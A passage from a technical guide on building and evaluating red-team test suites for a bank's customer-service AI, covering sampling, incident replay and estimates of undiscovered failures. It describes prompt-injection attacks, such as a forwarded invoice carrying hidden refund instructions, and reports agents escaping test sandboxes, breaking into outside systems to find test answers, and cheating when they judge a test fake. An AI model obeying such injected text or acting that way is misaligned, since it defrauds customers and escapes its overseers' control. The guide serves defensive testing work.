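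Moving the budget towards early successes risks abandoning a vulnerable cell before finding its weakness. If 5% of the attacks in a cell work, there is a 60% chance that the first ten will all fail. The designer should therefore set a minimum number of attacks for every cell.

A search can also find the judge's mistakes instead of the assistant's. When the judge wrongly flags a response as a failure, an automated attacker counts the attack as a success and produces more like it. People should check apparent successes while the search is running, before it uses the rest of its budget on false alarms.

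### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

How much a fixed suite misses depends on the defence, but it can be a great deal. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers could study each defence and devote substantial resources to beating it, so the 90% figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary fraudster would succeed. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts.

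CAISI's hijacking tests and Dimino and colleagues' results, both described earlier, support the same conclusion. Timm and colleagues expect dynamic attacks to matter most for the strongest models, because static attacks tend to stop working against them. Timm and colleagues' zero results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show how those models would do against an adaptive attacker.

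A fixed suite is still worth running because it takes few resources and everyone can repeat it under the same conditions. A system that fails it, as Grok 4.5 did, is vulnerable even to attacks that weren't adapted to it.

A system can also pass a fixed suite without being able to recognise harmful requests. Maple and colleagues point out that developers may train a system to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. They keep their benchmark's exact attacks secret, partly to stop developers from tuning systems to them. The bank's designer can check for such training by putting harmless requests into the same disguises. If the assistant refuses to give the branch's opening hours in a role-play, its refusals of role-play attacks are weak evidence that it can recognise fraud.

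### What a success rate from a search means

Random attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time and expert attacks 77% of the time on the same version of Grok, with the same techniques and goals. Both numbers are correct, but only the 6.3% estimates the success rate for a defined population, the attacks that the sampling rule can produce. A new random draw of 1,000 should give a similar figure. The 77% applies only to the attacks that one red-teamer chose to include. A less experienced person might have got 40%, and the same person might have got 90% with another month.

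Computer-based exams that adapt to the candidate show the problem even more clearly. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests using them as a model for adversarial testing. The chance that a system resists an attack is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*r* − *a*)))

Here *r* is the system's robustness, *a* is the attack's strength, and *d* is how sharply the attack separates strong systems from weak ones. For a given *d*, an attack is most informative when *a* equals *r*, which gives it a 50% chance of success. A good adaptive test therefore moves towards attacks that succeed about half the time, however robust the system is. Two systems could both end up with a 50% success rate even if one needed far stronger attacks to get there. The useful result is therefore the strength of the attacks, which testers can measure only after trying them on several other systems.

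Selecting the attacks that perform best also overstates their success rates. If 1,000 attacks each worked on half of all goals, about four of them would succeed on all eight goals in a first screen by luck, giving them a measured success rate of 100% when their true rate is 50%. Timm and colleagues reduced this problem by using new goals for the second screen. Their final 72 goals include the 32 from the two screens, so a small bias probably remains.

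A search can produce a proper rate if the designer treats each complete search as one test. For example, she could draw 60 goals at random and give the same attacker 500 attempts at each. If the attacker achieves none of them, the upper bound is about 4.9% of goals for that attacker and that number of attempts. The attacker must start afresh on each goal, because carrying tricks over from one goal to the next would mean the 60 results were no longer independent. Real attackers do carry tricks over, so this measures a more restricted attacker than the bank will face.

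### Importance sampling

The designer might hope to test mainly the dangerous cells and correct for it afterwards. Importance sampling does this by giving each result a weight:

weight = chance of the case in the target distribution / chance of drawing it in the test

The earlier generator produces 90% role-play cases and 10% encoding cases. If the designer takes five cases from each cell, a role-play case has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and an encoding case has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If one encoding case fails, the estimated failure rate for the generator's output is 0.2/10, or 2%, compared with 1.8/10, or 18%, if one role-play case fails instead.

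The method can save many tests. Suppose the assistant fails on 1% of the refund list overall, with a failure rate of 5.5% for hidden instructions and 0.1% for the other five techniques. A random sample of 600 cases estimates the overall rate with a standard error of 0.41 percentage points. If half the 600 cases use hidden instructions, and the designer weights the results correctly, the standard error is 0.27 points. She would need almost 1,400 random cases to match that. But if the assistant turns out to fail on only 0.1% of hidden instructions and about 1.2% of the other cases, the same plan gives a standard error of 0.52 points, which is worse than random sampling.

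She has to choose the target distribution herself, because importance sampling doesn't provide one. If she thinks fraudsters will use role-play and encoding equally often, every weight in the ten-case example becomes 1, and a single failure in either cell gives an estimate of 10%. With the earlier weights, the same encoding failure gave an estimate of 2%. To choose between the two estimates, she needs a belief about how often attackers will use each method.

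The tester also needs to know the chance of drawing each case, and that chance must be above zero for every case in the target distribution. A red-teamer who picks attacks by instinct can't state those chances. An automated search could record the chance of each choice it made, but if it never tries attacks in Polish, no weight can make up for the missing cases. The ordinary formulas for the margin of error also assume that one result doesn't affect what the tester tries next.

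### A mixed design for the bank

Hamlet and Taylor distinguish tests meant to expose failures, which are deliberately unusual and so don't represent normal use, from representative tests, which may rarely expose a failure. The bank wants both an estimate and a list of things to repair, so it should run a separate set of tests for each.

The current plan spends all 2,400 cases on random draws. The designer can free some of them by cutting each class of harm to the smallest number that still supports its limit:

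| Part | Cases | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random, abusive content | 46 | Failure rate below 10%, with at most one failure |
| Random, wrongful refunds | 474 | Below 1%, with at most one failure |
| Random, disclosure of data | 299 | Below 1%, with no failures |
| Random, help with fraud | 1,197 | Below 0.25%, with no failures |
| Search | 384 | Finding failures to repair |

With this change, the largest weighted bound in the severity calculation rises from about 0.064 to 0.10, because disclosure now gets 299 cases instead of 470. The increase seems worth accepting, since under the earlier plan nobody was looking for attacks outside the lists.

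At ten attempts per case, the search part has 3,840 attempts. The designer could spread a quarter of them evenly over the 24 cells, 40 to each. She could then give half to the cells where the assistant's replies came closest to a failure, and reserve the last quarter for experts who ignore the map. The automated attacker can do most of the first pass, and the experts can take over where it gets stuck.

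The bank should do most of the searching first and repair the failures it finds. It should then freeze the version it plans to launch and run the random tests on that version, using cases that neither the engineers nor the searchers have seen. The searchers should also save some attempts for the final version, because a repair can introduce a new vulnerability.

The results for refunds might read as follows:

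> In the random part, the assistant failed on one of 474 cases drawn from the list. At 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than 1% of the list. In the search part, two testers and an automated attacker spent five days and tried 900 times to get refunds. They could see the assistant's replies but not its instructions. They found seven confirmed failures using three methods, one of which is not on the list.

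Adding the two parts would give eight failures but no sensible number to divide them by. A more skilled team might have found 20 failures in the same assistant over those five days. The seven failures are also consistent with the random result, because an attack can be missing from the list, or so rare on it that 474 draws would usually miss it.

The bank has to judge the seven successful attacks separately from the random sample's result. If the method that isn't on the list lets anyone take money, the bank should fix the weakness before launch, even though the random part passed. The designer can then prepare a version of the method for each of the 3,000 goals, which lengthens the list to 21,000 cases, and draw a new random sample from it. She shouldn't just add the seven attacks to the old sample, because they would be included for having succeeded, and the combined sample would no longer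 estimate the failure rate for any list.

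## Using past incidents

Suppose a fraudster steals money through the assistant a month after the bank launches it. He emails a fake invoice to one of the bank's customers, who forwards it to the assistant and asks what the charge is for. The attached file falsely states that the shop has approved a refund and gives an account number. The assistant pays $180 into that account. The bank finds out nine days later, when the customer asks about the payment.

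The designer can use this incident to test the repair, write new cases, look for gaps in her map and reconsider the severity weights. She shouldn't use it, or the bank's full incident log, to decide what share of the tests each technique gets.

### Repeating the exact case

The simplest use is to check that the repair stops the attack that prompted it. The designer should do this in a copy of the system that can't move real money:

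1. Save the email, the file, the state of the customer's account, and the version of the assistant that failed.
2. Run the case on that version until it fails again. If it never does, the copy is probably missing something.
3. Remove only the suspected cause and run the case again.
4. Repair the assistant, then repeat both runs on the new version.

The third step comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 offline tests from 96 reported incidents involving AI agents. Each test has a matched control, a copy with only the reported cause removed. For example, in July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. The reported cause was that development work and the live site shared a database, so the control used a temporary one instead. Current models deleted the live data in about half the runs with the shared database and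 in none of the 15 control runs.

As a control, the bank tests the same invoice without the false notice. If the assistant still pays, it may be mistaking questions about charges for refund requests, and a repair aimed at the notice would not address the cause.

Suppose the old version pays in 14 of 20 attempts and never pays in the control. If the new version refuses all 20 times, the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 14% per attempt. The designer needs 299 refusals without a failure to bring that bound below 1%. She can count attempts instead of cases here because the claim is about only one case, so even 299 refusals don't show what the assistant would do with a different invoice.

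### Writing variants of the mechanism

The designer describes the incident's cause in a sentence that would also apply to other attacks. She might write, "The assistant accepts a document's claim that someone has approved a payment." A narrower sentence about fake invoices from shops would lead to tests that nearly copy the incident. A broader one, such as "the assistant is too trusting", wouldn't help her decide what to test. She can check her sentence by asking whether she could build a control case that lacks the cause it names.

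She then varies the other features of the attack, perhaps using three kinds of document, three supposed approvers, three languages and three places to put the notice. That makes 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen cases can cover every pair of settings. She should also withhold some of the variants from the engineers until they have finished the repair.

If the new version never fails on the original invoice but pays out on eight of 30 variants that the engineers haven't seen, they have probably taught the assistant to recognise that invoice and left the weakness in place. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested defences that matched the text of an agent's action. These defences still let through some of the harm when the testers reworded the attacks. In the same tests, asking the user to confirm the action, or tracking where the agent's data came from, prevented all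 the harm.

The designer should report the eight failures in 30 variants with the results of the search, not with the random sample.

### Looking for the incident's cell

Next, someone who didn't draw the map should try to place the incident on it. There are three possible results:

- If no cell fits, the map needs a new row or dimension.
- If a cell fits but none of its tests resembled the incident, the cell needs more varied tests.
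- If the suite had similar tests and the assistant passed them, the designer should look for errors by the judge, too few attempts, or a difference between the test system and the real one.

The bank's test suite already had a cell for the invoice attack, defined as a wrongful refund caused by hidden instructions in English, in a file attached to a single email. But in every test in that cell, the attacker wrote to the assistant from his own account, and nobody had tested what happens when an honest customer forwards the attack.

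The designer could add the sender to her map as a new dimension with two settings, the attacker himself or an honest customer. This would double the 288 combinations if she applied it everywhere, but would add 48 if she applied it only to hidden instructions, where it probably matters most.

Past incidents are useful because they don't depend on the designer's imagination. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that many lists of AI risks start from regulations or theory, and that researchers worry such lists miss failures in deployed systems. The bank's map could miss them too, since it came mostly from its own staff's ideas about what might go wrong.

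### Reconsidering severity

The severity weights were judgements about harms that hadn't happened yet. After an incident, the bank can record how much money it lost, how many people the attack affected, how long it went unnoticed, and whether staff could reverse the damage.

Suppose the investigators find that the fraudster sent the invoice to 900 customers. Twelve of them forwarded it, and the assistant paid out seven refunds totaling $1,260. When the managers gave wrongful refunds a weight of 3, they were thinking of one dishonest customer getting one refund. They might now raise the weight, or create a separate class for attacks that spread through honest customers.

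They should also ask what the same attack could have cost. If the invoices had been for $1,800 instead of $180, the loss might have been ten times as large with no change in the assistant's behaviour. Setting the weight from the actual loss would make it depend on how much this fraudster chose to invoice.

### The case for testing old attacks

Known attacks are easy to reuse. A fraudster needs little skill to copy a published trick and can try it on many banks until one hasn't fixed the problem. Ordinary computer security relies on this reasoning. For example, the EPSS scale mentioned earlier bases its predictions on records of past exploitation. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an old exploit usually keeps working on an unpatched program, while an update to a model may stop a jailbreak by accident.

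Newer models still make many of the old mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran their tests on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of the control runs. Each test cost $3.28 on average to build, so a developer can afford to rerun the whole collection before every release.

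These results are good evidence that old failures persist, but weaker evidence that attackers repeat their attacks. Of the 72 incidents in the study that caused real harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent missed a hazard while doing an ordinary task.

### What incident records leave out

Public databases can supply incidents that the bank hasn't experienced. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AIID covers alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

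Neither was designed for testers of AI agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compared them with a new catalogue of 487 agent-related events:

| Source | What it records | What a test designer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near-harms, linked to public reports | Consistent details of how an agent failed, since the fields for causes are optional |
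| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards from news stories, with the harm, severity, people affected and location | An explicit field for how an agent failed |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems | How often attackers use each technique |
| Agent Incident Registry | The agent's role and tools, how the trouble began, and whether anyone suffered harm | Failure rates, and enough data on financial losses to analyse |

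The databases are more useful for test ideas than for estimating how often incidents occur. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that AIID depends on the media, which prefer surprising or controversial stories. Contributors submit only a small fraction of those stories, nearly all in English, so a routine error like a wrongful $180 refund would probably never appear.

Duplicates are another problem. As of March 2026, AIID had 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Counting reports would therefore include the average incident about four times, and a famous one many more. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records as duplicates.

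A few prolific sources can also affect the figures. In 336 of the registry's records, an agent based on generative AI took the action itself, and 24% of these involved actual harm. One website was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved actual harm. Without that website, the share rises to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, which supplied about half the records, it is 40%. The share depends heavily on who published, so it can't measure how dangerous agents are in use.

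Some reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two others conflicted with their sources. According to the headline of one, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The designer should find the most detailed account available before building a test.

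The bank's own log avoids some of these problems, but it contains only the attacks that staff noticed. Suppose it lists 40 attacks using false claims of authority and five using hidden instructions. To estimate how many attacks staff miss, the designer could secretly send 20 harmless imitations of each kind through the live system. If staff notice 16 of the false claims but only one of the hidden instructions, the detection rates are about 80% and 5%. The true numbers of attacks would then be about 40/0.8 = 50 and 5/0.05 = 100, making hidden instructions the more common attack. One detection in 20 is too few for a precise correction, but it is enough to show that the log is unreliable for hidden instructions.

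A low count may also reflect a defence the bank no longer has. Encoded attacks might be rare in the log because an old mail filter removed unusual characters. If the bank has replaced the filter, they could become common with no earlier sign in the log. Conversely, after a successful repair, the log still contains many examples of an attack that fraudsters have abandoned.

Finally, the worst outcome may not have happened yet. If none of the bank's 50 logged incidents was a large-scale fraud, the upper bound on such frauds' share of incidents is about 5.8%, or one in 17. Even this bound assumes the 50 were a random sample of what could happen, which they weren't.

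### The cost of copying incident shares

Despite these problems, a manager may suggest dividing the tests in the same proportions as the incidents. Suppose 40 of the 50 logged incidents used false claims of authority. A proportional split would give that family 80% of the 2,400 cases, or 1,920. The other five families would share the remaining 480, an average of 96 each.

This table compares that plan with two others. The upper bounds assume that the designer draws each family's cases at random from a stated list and that no case fails.

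| Plan | Random cases, false authority | Upper bound | Random cases, each other family | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the incident shares | 1,920 | 0.16% | 96 | 3.1% |
| Equal shares | 400 | 0.75% | 400 | 0.75% |
| Reserve 20% for incident tests | 320 | 0.93% | 320 | 0.93% |

Copying the incident shares lowers the bound for one family by about 0.6 percentage points and raises it for the other five by about 2.3. This is a bad tradeoff if fraudsters can switch techniques.

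The proportions also depend on how the bank counts. If the 40 incidents came from ten fraudsters who each tried the same trick four times, and the other ten incidents were unrelated, the bank could reasonably count 20 campaigns instead of 50 incidents. The technique's share would fall from 80% to 50%, and its tests from 1,920 to 1,200.

The third plan sets aside 480 cases for exact repeats and variants of past incidents, and splits the other 1,920 equally among the families. The bank gets a thorough test of known attacks, and the bound for every family stays below 1%. This plan seems the best of the three for a new assistant, because its incident log is short and its attackers are still learning.

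The bank's current design has less room for incident tests, because 2,016 of its 2,400 cases are random draws for the four harms. The designer should take them from the remaining 384 cases, for example by using 150 for incidents and leaving 234 for finding new attacks.

### Testing the map by date

Anyone can draw a map that fits the incidents they already know about. A harder test is whether a map drawn in the past would have had a place for what happened next:

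1. Choose a cut-off date, collect incidents from before and after it, and merge the duplicates.
2. Draw the map using only the earlier incidents and other information that was public by then. Make no more changes to it.
3. Ask two people who didn't draw the map to place each later incident on it separately. An incident that fits only a row for unclassified attacks counts as a miss.
4. Count how many later incidents have a cell, and how many of those cells the suite actually tested.

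Suppose the designer finds 40 later incidents, and her old map has cells for 31 of them. The map missed the other nine, or 22.5%. If the 40 were a random sample of future incidents, the upper bound on the share the map would miss is about 36%. If the old suite had tests in the right cells for only 22 of the 40, it included the relevant kind of attack for 55% of the incidents.

For its own incidents, the bank can also run the old suite on the version that failed. This is worth doing even if the suite covered that kind of attack. The old map had a cell for the invoice attack and the suite had tests in that cell, but the assistant could have passed them all and still paid the fraudster.

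The test by date can easily give an inflated score. A map with a single cell called "harmful request" would score 100%, so the designer should report how many cells the map has. She may also remember later incidents while drawing a map that is meant to predate them, and an AI model that helps her may have learned about them in training.

Repeated incidents can also inflate the score. AIID's editors call an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known one (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). A later variant of an earlier incident will almost always fall into an existing cell, so the designer should count variants separately.

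An incident's listed date may be later than the events themselves. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, but the events took place between April and July. The designer should sort incidents by the date of the first public report, because that determines what she could have known, and mark any that happened before the cut-off but became public afterwards. If the map misses one of those, it was already incomplete when she drew it.

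Such a test would have plenty of material. AIID had 869 incidents in January 2025, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), so the database added almost 500 in the next 14 months. Many will be unrelated to attacks on AI systems, and the designer would have to remove those first.

Kumar and colleagues made a related comparison, without splitting the incidents by date. They sorted the 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark by their registry's 12 attack surfaces (the parts of a system open to attack) and found they covered only three. Every case involved an attacker, whereas the registry includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered. InjecAgent is narrow by design, because it was built to test hidden instructions, but a company that used it as its only test would miss many other kinds of failure. Repeating the comparison with only the incidents disclosed after InjecAgent's release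 would test how well the benchmark covers later incidents.

### Agents that reached outside systems

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed what the developers' own tests had missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym and looking for its answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they improvised.

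Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

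Existing tests covered parts of this behaviour. ExploitGym measured whether a model could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had studied cheating on tests for years. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while taking ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI also plans to run alignment tests on models that it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the attack.

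Like the bank, Anthropic had a suitable category but no test with the right conditions. It had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, but it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and could not be solved within its limits. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents.

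Its response included all four uses of an incident. It replayed the original records with newer models, starting just before the harmful actions. It also wrote three new kinds of scenario, which are now a standard part of its pre-release testing. One of them tests for the same problem in ordinary programming work instead of security exercises. It identified the gap in its earlier tests and revised its view of how much damage these known weaknesses could do.

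The replays show that one exact case isn't enough. Claude Opus 5 backed off every time in the replay of one incident and almost never in another. In the new security scenario, it took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs, compared with 82% for Claude Mythos 5, one of the models behind the original incidents. Anthropic warns against reading these percentages as rates in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour. The models did serious harm only when they had concluded, correctly in these tests, that something about the situation was fake.

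Another scenario was a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore at least detect the problem in a model that has it. Without that comparison, the released models' result would be hard to interpret, because the copy might have been too crude to prompt an attack from any model.

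Both companies also changed how they run tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false. OpenAI is restricting its test environments' connections to other systems and adding ways to stop a test quickly.

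No outsider attacked the models in any of these incidents. The bank's map doesn't cover such failures, because all six of its techniques involve someone trying to trick the assistant. An honest customer who sends two confusing emails about the same purchase might also get a refund that the rules forbid. The designer should test for this separately, using a random sample of the bank's real mail.

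## Deciding when to stop and when to renew the suite

In five days, the bank's search for wrongful refunds found seven failures from three attack methods. The designer wants to know whether a sixth day would uncover a fourth method. She can't learn this from the random tests, because they estimate how often the assistant fails, not how many attack methods remain undiscovered.

Two old methods estimate what a search has missed. One goes back to Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War, and ecologists use the other to count animals.

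### The chance that the next test shows something new

Suppose a program writes 1,000 refund attacks, choosing each in the same random way. The assistant fails on 60 of them, and the designer sorts the failures into 14 kinds:

| How often the kind occurred | Kinds | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 5 | 5 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 |
| Three times | 2 | 6 |
| More often | 4 | 43 |

The Good-Turing estimate uses only the top row:

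chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / number of tests = 5/1,000 = 0.5%

This works because a test picked at random from the 1,000 has a 5 in 1,000 chance of showing a kind of failure that the other 999 missed, since five tests showed a kind that occurred only once. The next test will be compared with 1,000 tests rather than 999, so its chance of showing a new kind of failure is about the same.

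The designer can use the same table to estimate how many new kinds a longer search would find. If the designer runs *r* times as many additional tests as were in the original search, the expected number of new kinds is roughly *r* × (kinds seen once) − *r*² × (kinds seen twice) + *r*³ × (kinds seen three times), and so on. For another 500 tests, *r* is 0.5 and the expected number is about two. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) shows that this formula is close to the best available when the new search is no longer than the old one. For much longer searches, its estimates become too erratic to use.

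The 0.5% is only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any mix of kinds, but with 1,000 tests that bound is about 16 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The designer can get a tighter bound because new kinds of failure can't be more common than failures of all kinds. With 60 failures in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 7.4%, which is still far above 0.5%.

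### From butterflies to software

*STADS*, or "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species" (Böhme, 2018), brought these methods from ecology to software testing. Böhme's testing tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. Each input is like an animal caught in a forest, and the path the input takes through the code is like the animal's species.

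In one example, the fuzzer tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below one in a million. The time since the last discovery would have misled a tester who relied on it alone, because it fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds between those two points even though discoveries had become much rarer.

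The number of kinds seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice also give a rough minimum for how many kinds exist. The usual formula adds (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) to the number already found. For the bank, this is 14 + 25/6, or about 18 kinds. After a day, Böhme's fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days added only about two percentage points.

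The method assumes that the generator's odds stay the same during the search. Böhme's fuzzer changed its odds as it ran, because it kept and further altered inputs that had found new paths. The estimates were still fairly good in long runs on six programs, but a forecast made ten minutes into the image-library test was too low. It predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, and the real figure was 83.3%. An automated attacker that learns from the assistant's replies could outpace a forecast in the same way.

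Böhme also requires the same input to produce the same behaviour every time, but AI systems often respond differently to the same input. The designer can work around this by counting each attempt, with its random variation, as a separate draw.

### Two teams and their overlap

Capture-recapture needs two searches of the same system. Suppose team A finds 30 kinds of failure, team B finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30 kinds, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the kinds that exist, its 24 kinds imply a total of 60:

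total ≈ 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 of an estimated 60 kinds, so about 18 remain to be found. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap: it would be 72 with ten kinds in common and 51 with 14, and chance could easily produce either overlap.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, note that software engineers already use the overlap between independent inspectors to estimate how many faults a program has. Independence is hard to achieve with red teams, whose members read the same papers and try the same famous tricks first. Here is a case in which 100 kinds exist:

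| | Kinds that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known tricks | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Obscure tricks | 60 | 6 | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 24 | about 12 |

The teams never spoke to each other, and within each row their finds overlap only as much as they would by chance. But both teams find well-known tricks more easily, so their finds overlap more overall than those of two teams with unrelated habits would. The formula again gives about 60, so the bank would think it had missed 18 kinds when it had missed 58.

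The estimate can also be too high. If team A specialises in encoding and team B in role-play, for example, their finds will overlap very little. For a safety decision, an estimate that is too low is more dangerous, so the designer should treat 60 as a probable minimum unless she deliberately gave the teams different work. She could also hire a third team with a different background, such as fraud investigators who have never read a paper on jailbreaking, and see how many of their finds are new.

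### What counts as a kind

Both estimates depend on how the designer sorts the failures into kinds. If she treats each of the 60 failures in the first example as its own kind, every kind occurs once and the Good-Turing estimate is 6%, the same as the failure rate. If she puts them all under "wrongful refund", no kind occurs only once and the estimate is zero.

The capture-recapture estimate changes just as much with the breadth of the categories. With broad categories, the teams' lists might shrink to ten and nine kinds with eight in common, which suggests that there are about 11 kinds in all and that the teams have found every one. With narrow categories, the lists might grow to 60 and 50 kinds with ten in common, which suggests 300 in all.

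For the bank, it is probably best to count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would stop both. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer this as one option, counting a failure as new if the existing repairs wouldn't deal with it. They also let testers compare failures by similarity, as long as adding more examples never turns a familiar failure into a new one.

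Timm and colleagues estimate the number of distinct jailbreaks for their leaderboard without drawing a sharp line between kinds. They ignore techniques that all the jailbreaks share, then measure the similarity of two jailbreaks by dividing the number of remaining techniques they have in common by the number that appear in either. If ten equally weighted jailbreaks all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. This estimate is a good check on a red team that reports a long list of successes, but it is based on how the attacks were built, and two differently built attacks may exploit the same weakness.

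The designer should write down her chosen definition before the search and have someone else sort a sample of the failures afterward. If the two often disagree, she should calculate the estimates both ways.

### Rules for stopping

The random part of the bank's suite needs no new stopping rule, because the designer fixed the number of cases in advance. During a search, however, she will want to check the results every day and stop when new discoveries become rare. The Good-Turing estimate fluctuates as testing continues, so if she stops the first time it falls below a threshold, she will tend to stop on a day when it happens to be too low.

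Li and colleagues solve this with an upper bound that the designer can check after every test. They describe it as a gambling game. A gambler starts with one coin and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value *u*. If he stakes everything each time, a test that finds no new kind of failure multiplies his money by 1 + *u*, and a test that finds one multiplies it by *u*. If the chance is *u* or more, the game is at best fair, so he has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. If he reaches 20, the designer can rule out *u*.

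For a *u* of 1%, this gambler needs 302 tests in a row without a new kind, because 1.01 to the power of 302 is just over 20. That is close to the 299 needed for a single fixed test. But one discovery would nearly ruin him, so the full method averages over many bet sizes and starting points, and it needs more than 302 tests. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing bound that was not adjusted for repeated checking. Li and colleagues also show how to use an AI judge for some of the labels without losing the guarantee.

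A simpler tool is a discovery curve, which *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses to compare AI agents. It plots the share of harmful goals the attacker has achieved against the number of strategies tried. A steep curve means the attacker succeeds after trying few strategies, and the area under the curve distinguishes agents that reach the same final success rate but take different amounts of effort to attack.

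A flat curve may only mean that the searcher has run out of ideas, so the bank should try a different searcher before it stops the search. One reasonable rule is to finish the minimum number of attacks in every cell, then stop when two different searchers in a row have each spent a full day without finding a new kind of attack. The bank can require more days for fraud than for rude replies. No formula gives the right number of days, which will depend partly on the bank's budget.

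After a repair, the designer has to restart the counts. The repaired assistant may have lost some weaknesses and gained others, so combining the old results with the new ones would not accurately describe either version.

### Whose next test?

The bank could reach an estimate of 0.1% and still lose money the next morning, because the estimate covers only the next test from the same generator. Böhme compares this limit to that of a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. If the bank's program writes attacks only in English, its Good-Turing estimate can fall to almost zero without a single test in Polish.

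A July 2026 paper by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas replaces the fuzzer with real users to estimate something closer to what a developer cares about. If testers record which defect each user meets, they can estimate the chance that the next user will meet an undiscovered defect by dividing the number of defects that occur exactly once by the number of records. They call this estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average.

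The estimate isn't a bound in the sense used for the bank's claims. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 records, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulated samples, so a developer who relied on it would have been too optimistic almost half the time. All their tests used simulated data.

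The method also needs three things that a bank may not have:

- The records must show every user's encounter, as automatic crash reports do. A list of bugs that people bothered to report won't work, because most people don't report a bug that is already on the list.
- The records must include users who had no trouble. Otherwise the result is the share of failures that are new, not the share of users who will meet one.
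- Future users must resemble the ones in the trial.

The bank could meet these conditions for honest customers by running a trial with a random group of them, but it can't recruit a random group of next year's fraudsters. The guarantee from Li and colleagues has the same limit, since it requires tests drawn from real use or from a distribution that differs from real use in a known way.

No published study appears to apply Good-Turing or capture-recapture to hostile prompts against a language model. The closest work, by Li and colleagues, used ordinary coding sessions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to situations that a machine-learning system has met too rarely, as well as those it has never met, but it is also about normal deployment. The bank can still use the estimates to decide when a particular generator is no longer worth running, but it shouldn't quote them as the chance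 of a new attack.

### When developers and models know the tests

A suite also becomes less useful with use. Engineers who see which cases failed will fix those cases, and a public test can end up in a model's training data. Maple and colleagues add that developers can tune a system to a published judge as well as to published prompts. They cite a review that found most public benchmarks stay useful only briefly.

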